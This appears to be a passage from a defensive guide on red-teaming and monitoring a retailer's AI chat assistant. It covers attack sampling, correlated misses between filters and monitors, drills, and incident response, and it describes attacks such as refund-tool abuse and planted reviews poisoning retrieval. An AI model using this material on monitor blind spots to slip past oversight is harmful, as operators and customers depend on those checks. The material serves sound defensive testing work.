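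Running 100 attacks 149 times each would take 14,900 conversations, about 15% of the assistant's normal daily traffic. The testers could instead run each attack 20 times, then run the ten that could do the most harm another 129 times each, for a total of 3,290 conversations. They should choose those ten by possible harm, not by whether they worked in the first round, because the first round will have missed many of the rarer successes.

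The attempts also have to differ enough to provide new information. If an assistant always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message 149 times reveals no more than sending it once. Testers can change the wording and start a new conversation each time. They should test long conversations separately, since OWASP warns that an attack that fails in a single message can still succeed over many turns.

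### Grading, fixing and retesting

A strange reply isn't always a security problem. SRLabs follows an attack on the model until it causes a real action or disclosure. OWASP grades a finding by how much harm it would do in its context and how likely someone is to try it. If the assistant can act on its own, the grade should also reflect whether the effect lasts beyond one session and whether anyone can reverse it. The same weakness could get the lowest grade if it made a shoe shop's assistant write a poem, and a high one if it made a pharmacy's assistant give wrong advice about a medicine.

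A severe finding matters even if the attack rarely succeeds. An attack that reveals a customer's address once in 50 tries is more serious than one that produces a rude reply every time. But OWASP allows an operator to accept some risks if monitoring detects the attack and staff can respond before it does much harm.

The most serious findings shouldn't wait for the final report. If a tester gets the assistant to pay refunds without review, the tester should telephone the retailer, and the retailer should switch off the tool that day. A permanent repair takes longer. Scarfone and colleagues advise against rushing changes through outside the normal process and recommend looking for the cause of each finding.

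For the refund service, adding the testers' exact text to a list of forbidden phrases would stop only that version of the attack. A better repair would take the decision away from the model, for example with a fixed rule in the payment software that sends every refund above €50 to a person. An attacker could still claim many small refunds, so the software would also need a daily limit.

The testers then repeat the original attack and some variations. The number of attempts matters here too. If a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%, there is still a two in three chance that twenty attempts will all fail and the repair will look complete. The retest should also include ordinary requests, because a repair might stop the attack by blocking every refund, including legitimate ones.

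For each finding, the final report should give the attack's success rate, the number of attempts, the access required, the layer that failed and the retest result. It should also list the attacks that failed and the parts that nobody tested. OWASP treats an untested part as a finding in itself, which keeps readers from assuming that the retrieval system, for example, passed because the report does not mention it.

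### What a clean report can support

Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time. A vendor might change the model a week later, and the report would no longer describe the assistant in use. Staff sometimes tighten the settings before a test and loosen them afterwards, so the report describes settings that were in place for only a fortnight.

A penetration test may find nothing because the system is secure, but also because the scope was narrow, the testers were unskilled or a weakness rarely shows. If testers tried an attack 149 times without success, the retailer has good evidence that this attack works less than once in 50 tries against this version. It has learned much less about attacks the testers didn't think of.

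The effort behind a failed attack can be more informative than the result alone. According to OpenAI, by the end of the British tests, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. A retailer could ask its testers to report how long they worked on each part and what stopped them.

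### How often to test

Scarfone and colleagues suggest that an annual penetration test may be enough, because these tests are expensive and can disrupt the service. They recommend cheaper, more frequent checks in between. Their advice dates from 2008, long before operators had to deal with a supplier changing a language model several times a year.

| Approach | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
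| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual test | Skilled people examine the whole system and combine weaknesses | The result may be out of date within weeks |
| Retest after a change | It checks the new part while the change is still easy to reverse | Someone has to know about the change, and it may affect parts that nobody retests |
| Bug bounty | Many people with different skills look for weaknesses, with no closing date | Strangers attack the service, and staff have to sort their reports |
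| Continuous automated testing | It can repeat hundreds of attacks every night | It mostly finds variations of known attacks, and people still have to check the results |

The test should be repeated after changes to the model, the operator's instructions, the filters, the tools or the retrieved documents, as well as after changes to the website. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations whenever a client changes the model or its version.

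In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and pays for each valid report. This suits a large operator whose own staff can check the reports quickly. The company has to specify which results earn money, since anyone can get an assistant to write something silly. It also needs the vendor and the model developer to accept the rules, and they may be reluctant to authorise attacks by people they can't name in advance. A month without reports is weak evidence that the assistant is secure, because no participant has to cover the whole system and perhaps nobody tried. HackerOne offers a compromise, selecting independent researchers for a particular test by their skills.

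Automated testing works well for known attacks. Kroll uses its own language models to write more varied attacks on other models, but it says such systems need expert supervision and a way to confirm their findings. Continuous scanning for new or forgotten systems is a separate service. This kind of scan found the unfinished chatbot with the customer data.

OpenAI concludes from its work with the two governments that ongoing collaborations can go deeper than one-off tests before a release. It was able to meet with the British testers roughly weekly and build special configurations for them, which a retailer couldn't afford to do.

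A retailer could instead commission one test of the whole system before launch and another each year. It would save the testers' attacks and have the vendor rerun them automatically after every change. If the assistant gained a new ability between annual tests, such as issuing refunds, the retailer would bring the testers back before customers could use that ability.

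## Checking that the layers work together

The same attack can get past every layer even when each performs well on its own. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the share of attacks that no layer stops or detects, but only if the layers miss attacks independently of one another.

### The combined miss rate

The invented assistant receives 200 harmful attempts a day, and its filters block 190. Two monitoring checks, each with 90% recall, together flag 81% of the other 10. Suppose reviewers then recognise 90% of the harmful conversations they read. The first column of the table assumes that attacks the filters miss are no harder for the monitor to detect than other attacks. The second column assumes that attacks that get past the filters also tend to get past the monitor, so its recall on those 10 falls to 30%.

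| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered despite the filters | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by monitoring | 8.1 | 3 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Never seen | 2.7 (1.4% of attempts) | 7.3 (3.7% of attempts) |

An ordinary test of the monitor might not reveal whether it shares the filters' mistakes. Suppose the operator runs all 200 attempts through the monitor, including those the filters block. It could flag 162 of them, a recall of 81%, whether or not it shares those mistakes. If it does share them, the filters would already have stopped 159 of the 162.

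A modest correlation is enough to cause this. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same messages, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The filters miss 5% of the attempts and the monitor misses 19%. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), about 1% of the attempts get past both, or 2 a day. If the correlation is 0.3, 3.5% get past both, or 7 a day.

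All 10 attackers got their answer in both columns, so monitoring and review can only limit repetition and later harm. If the operator closes each hole as soon as a reviewer finds it, an attacker can use it on average about 1.4 times in the first column and 3.7 times in the second. These averages are probably too low, because they assume that each repetition has an independent chance of being caught, and a monitor that missed an attack once will probably miss it again.

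### How often layers fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) multiplies the failure rates of several safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, which brings the risk down to one in ten billion if their failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

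*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools, using 560 proposed actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. A layer of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but the patterns and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

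Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.3 layers, and the patterns with a judge about 2.1.

These results don't show that fixed rules are always the better second layer. The patterns missed 53% of the actions in an area they weren't written for, and on another team's test set they were only about halfway to independence from the judges. The samples were too small to establish independence. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks, as a determined attacker would.

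Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks that adapted to each defence. They put up to seven safeguards around a small, older language model and attacked them separately, then together. With the strongest safeguard left out, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of the other six in separate tests, but 57% got past the six working together. Of the harmless messages, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards in separate tests, while the full system refused 83%. Some safeguards change the text that the model or the next safeguard receives, so the combination refused messages that no safeguard would have refused alone.

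The percentages would be different for a current commercial assistant, but both studies give an operator good reason to test the layers together, because testing them separately can make the system look better than it is.

### Where shared failures come from

A filter and a monitor built on the same base model are likely to classify a misleading message in the same way. Two different models can also learn the same mistake from the same training labels. If the labellers marked every request in businesslike language as harmless, both models may classify harmful requests in that style as harmless too.

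If both layers come from one vendor, a bad update or an outage can also affect both at once. But using different vendors may not help much against attacks. In Yang's tests, a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth between 1.26 and 1.38 layers, depending on whether a case passed to a person counted as caught.

Some failures come from the policy that all the layers apply. If the shop never wrote down that its heater is unsafe in a bathroom, the filter, the monitor and the reviewer may all accept an answer that says it is safe there, even though they work in different ways.

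Some messages are also harder to judge than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the request explained 71% of the association between most of their safeguards. For pairs of judges, Yang estimated 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. Neither study could show that similar technology caused the remaining association, so an operator can't count on removing it by using different technology.

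The best way to reduce shared failures is to give the layers different information and different ways of working. For example, the filter can check the wording of requests, payment software can enforce a maximum refund, and monitoring can detect a sudden rise in the day's total refunds. If the filter passes an innocently worded request for an excessive refund, the payment software still blocks it. Random sampling also helps because it selects conversations regardless of how any classifier rated them.

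Layers should also pass their warnings to one another. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFEHARNESS* that an input filter's flag usually doesn't make later checks stricter, and they describe a design for AI agents in which it does. A shop could have its monitor apply a lower threshold to messages that the filter nearly blocked. It shouldn't relax the monitor when the filter finds a message safe, because the monitor would then be more likely to miss what the filter missed.

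### An end-to-end drill

The hidden test cases for reviewers enter at the review queue. In an end-to-end drill, a tester instead types them into the chat window, so the same case tests the filters, the monitoring, the reviewers and the people who fix the problem.

Suppose the retailer plants 20 conversations over a fortnight, using harmful messages that got past the filter in earlier tests, because the monitor has to catch those. If the monitor flags 16, its recall on such messages is probably between 58% and 92%. If it flags 6, the range is about 15% to 52%. Twenty cases are therefore enough to distinguish the two columns of the first table, but not to measure recall precisely.

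The test set should also include two cases that don't involve an attacker, a wrong returns period and a customer in distress. A vendor that hosts several shops can also test for leaks between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting unique invented strings in one customer's data and searching for them in the answers given to other customers.

It makes sense to announce the first drill, so that staff can discover an out-of-date telephone number, or a night reviewer who can't open transcripts, without feeling caught out. Later drills should be unannounced, because people who expect a planted case read more carefully. As in a penetration test, someone outside the review queue has to know which cases are planted.

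Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend measuring how long detection takes and whether staff can undo a change. A drill can record four times, each measured from the assistant's answer. These results are invented.

| Time until | Refund above the limit | Wrong returns period | Message about self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 3 hours | Never flagged | 1 minute |
| Human reading | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 days, in the random sample | 9 minutes |
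| Decision | 4 hours | 6 days | 25 minutes |
| Fix | 2 days | 9 days | None needed |

The reviewer read the refund case 20 minutes after the flag, within the queue's one-hour limit. But the money had left more than three hours earlier, so the retailer should improve the monitoring before it hires another reviewer.

A layer's result can change a lot depending on whether anyone reads its flags. One judge in Yang's study passed 47 of the 560 actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those 47 count as caught, and 9.8% if nobody deals with them.

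The time to a fix runs until the assistant stops giving the wrong answer, which may be well after someone corrects the page. In the example, staff corrected the returns page on the seventh day, but the assistant kept quoting a stored copy for two more days. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring this delay separately.

The report on the drill should give the number of cases nobody found alongside the detection times. If the monitor flags 6 of the 20 cases, each within two minutes, the average time looks excellent but leaves out the other 14.

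### When the tester succeeds and nobody notices

A successful attack that nobody notices counts as two findings, one about prevention and one about detection. If the vendor blocks the attack but doesn't fix the monitor, the monitor will still miss the next attack of the same kind.

To find out why nobody noticed, staff can follow the case through the records:

- If the log doesn't contain the event, the monitor had nothing to work with, and the vendor has to repair the logging first.
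- If the log contains it but there was no flag, the monitor needs a new signal or a lower threshold.
- If there was a flag but nobody read it, the cause lies in the order of the queue, the staffing or the night cover.
- If a reviewer read the case and dismissed it, she may have lacked the sources or a clear rule.
- If she recognised the problem but nothing changed, nobody had the authority to act, or the person who had it never heard about it.

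Staff should then search the old logs for the pattern the tester used. Someone else may have found the weakness first, and a monitor that missed the test would also have missed an earlier attack of the same kind.

It is usually fine for the filter to block an attack without anyone noticing, because a person doesn't need to read every blocked message. If the tester's attack succeeds but a reviewer switches off the refund tool four minutes later, prevention has failed but the other layers have worked fairly well.

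### Routing a finding

The team that receives a finding often cannot repair it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list several places where a fix may belong, including instructions, retrieval filters, the model version, tool permissions and data sources. A simple rule is to assign prevention to the earliest layer that can enforce a fixed limit without interpreting language, and detection to another layer that works differently. If no fixed limit would help, prevention goes to the layer with the most relevant information.

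| Finding | Should have stopped it | Could have stopped or noticed it | Who fixes it | Regression test | Meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund above the limit | Payment software | Monitoring of daily refund totals | Vendor | Excessive requests, through the chat and sent directly to the tool | Switch off refunds |
| Planted review changes an answer | Retrieval | Output filter; monitoring of unusually dominant documents | Vendor | A planted review in the test copy | Stop retrieving reviews |
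| Wrong returns period | Approved reply to returns questions | Monitoring of quoted periods; sampled conversations | Retailer corrects the policy; vendor reloads it | The question in ten wordings after every change | Use a fixed reply |
| Urgent flag unread at night | On-call telephone | Morning check of unread flags | Retailer's queue manager | A planted urgent case one night a month | Offer outside helplines, not a chat with staff |

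Each repair needs one named owner and a date, even when two companies have to work on it. The vendor adds the regression test to the saved attacks it reruns after every change.

The test should go through the whole assistant. Yang added new patterns to the fixed rules, which cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. When the rules were combined with any three of the judges, the new patterns caught nothing more, because at least one of those judges already caught each action. A retest of the rule layer alone would have shown an improvement even though the combined system was no better.

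### Restricting or switching off the service

The operator should restrict the service immediately if the harm is serious or hard to reverse and could happen again before the repair is ready. It should choose the smallest restriction that reliably stops the harm, and take the chat offline if no smaller restriction would.

Lin and colleagues criticise safeguards that can only pass or block. Their design can return an agent to an earlier saved state and withdraw its tools in steps. In their own tests, the whole design cut the success rate of attacks by about 42% compared with an unprotected agent, but this figure doesn't show how much withdrawing tools in steps contributed.

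The retailer could prepare five steps:

1. Withdraw one document from retrieval.
2. Give a fixed reply on one subject.
3. Switch off one tool.
4. Allow only logged-in customers to use the assistant.
5. Replace the chat with a telephone number and an email address.

Suppose 30 customers a day ask for a refund above the limit and the repair takes two days. Switching off refunds (the third step) delays about 60 customers, while switching off the assistant (the fifth) ends 200,000 conversations. Switching off refunds is clearly better if the refund tool is the only problem. If the assistant is showing one customer's orders to another and nobody knows why, switching off the assistant is safer.

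During the drill, the person on call should take one of these steps. Automatic restriction is faster, but an attacker could trigger it to shut out real customers. It suits a single tool with a clear limit, such as a daily total for refunds.

The design by Lin and colleagues restores tools automatically after a period without problems. A shop should instead wait until the repair has passed its retest, because the attacker may only have paused.

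### Do the outer layers do most of the work?

Rapidflare writes that, in its experience, the layers outside the language model "do the bulk of the work" on a public site. This is believable in terms of traffic volume, because its bot check reduced the spam wave and its firewall turns away scanners that don't need an answer from the model. But the company doesn't publish the share of traffic that each layer stops, so readers can't check the proportion.

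The claim is much weaker if "work" means preventing serious harm. Suppose the edge controls block 10,000 junk messages a day and the filters block 190 harmful ones. The edge controls then do 98% of the blocking, but if each junk message would have cost half a cent to answer, they save €50 a day. One successful refund attack could easily cost more than that.

A count of blocked attacks can mislead in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards on a more cautious model. One blocked 514 of 800 attack messages but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those messages anyway.

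Rapidflare also counts monitoring and human review among its outer layers, and these can reveal serious problems that edge controls would miss. But its only detailed example is the spam, which did little damage. An operator could reasonably set up the edge controls first, since they are cheap and keep junk out of the logs, but their large numbers aren't a good reason to spend less on the filters or the reviewers.

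### Is testing too episodic?

Zhang and colleagues call red teaming "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory". Testers look for attacks that somebody has already imagined, and they stop when the contract ends, so a ten-day test covers less than 3% of the year. Zhang and colleagues still consider red teaming necessary, but object to relying on it alone.

The case for outsiders is that builders tend to trust their own numbers too much, as Rapidflare acknowledges.

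Monitoring results alone can't show how well a monitor works, because they leave out the cases it misses. In the first table, the worse monitor leads to 2.7 confirmed cases a day and the better one to 7.3. A manager who saw only those figures might think the worse monitor was better because its count is lower. Someone has to send in attacks with known answers to find out which monitor is better.

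The person testing the layers doesn't always have to be an outsider. Rapidflare's own staff found that 21 of their 22 active firewall signatures caught no attacks. But people tend to test what they already know. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attacks made with one method and 19% of those made with another, even though the second method used far fewer attempts. A team that knew only the first method would have published the 3% in good faith, unaware of the higher rate.

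Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rapidflare measured how many failures each approach finds. Between outside tests, the retailer could reasonably run a small monthly drill, planned by someone who didn't build the layer being tested. If the retailer can't afford both, the outside test is more important for an assistant that pays refunds than for one that only gives opening hours.

### Evidence to ask for

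Besides its penetration test and SOC 2 reports, Rapidflare offers customers its answers to a standard security questionnaire for cloud services. These documents are useful, but a buyer also needs evidence about each layer of the assistant and how the layers work together.

| Layer | Evidence to ask for | What isn't enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge controls | A month of blocked requests for each rule, with an estimate of the real users among them | A list of the products in use |
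| Safety filters | Misses and false alarms, with the number, type and language of the test messages; what happens during an outage | A single block rate |
| Retrieval and tools | Proof that a forbidden request fails even when the model makes it | Instructions telling the model to be careful |
| Logs | The complete record of a conversation the buyer has just held | A screenshot of a dashboard |
| Monitoring | Recall on attacks that got past the filters; time to a flag | The number of alerts |
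| Human review | Waiting times, including nights; results on hidden test cases | The number of closed cases |
| Decisions | Written criteria, the roles that decide, and how appeals ended | A promise that a person is involved |
| Penetration test | Scope, date, version, attempts per attack, open findings and retests | A certificate that a test took place |
| All layers together | The last drill, including the cases nobody found; one finding followed from discovery to regression test | Good scores for the separate layers |

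The record of the conversation should include the model version that answered. While Yang was collecting one judge's results, the service ran 50 of 112 batches on a different version from the one requested. In 36 of these, the change was visible only in the version recorded with each call.

An auditor can't get most of this evidence through the chat window. Zhang and colleagues note that outsiders who see only a system's inputs and outputs can't reliably trace the cause of a failure, and they ask cloud providers to offer controlled access to the necessary records. Until providers do, the buyer can ask the vendor to open the records on a shared screen and trace one planted case through every layer. A small retailer without the bargaining power to get the full list should at least ask for this demonstration and for the cases nobody found in the last drill.
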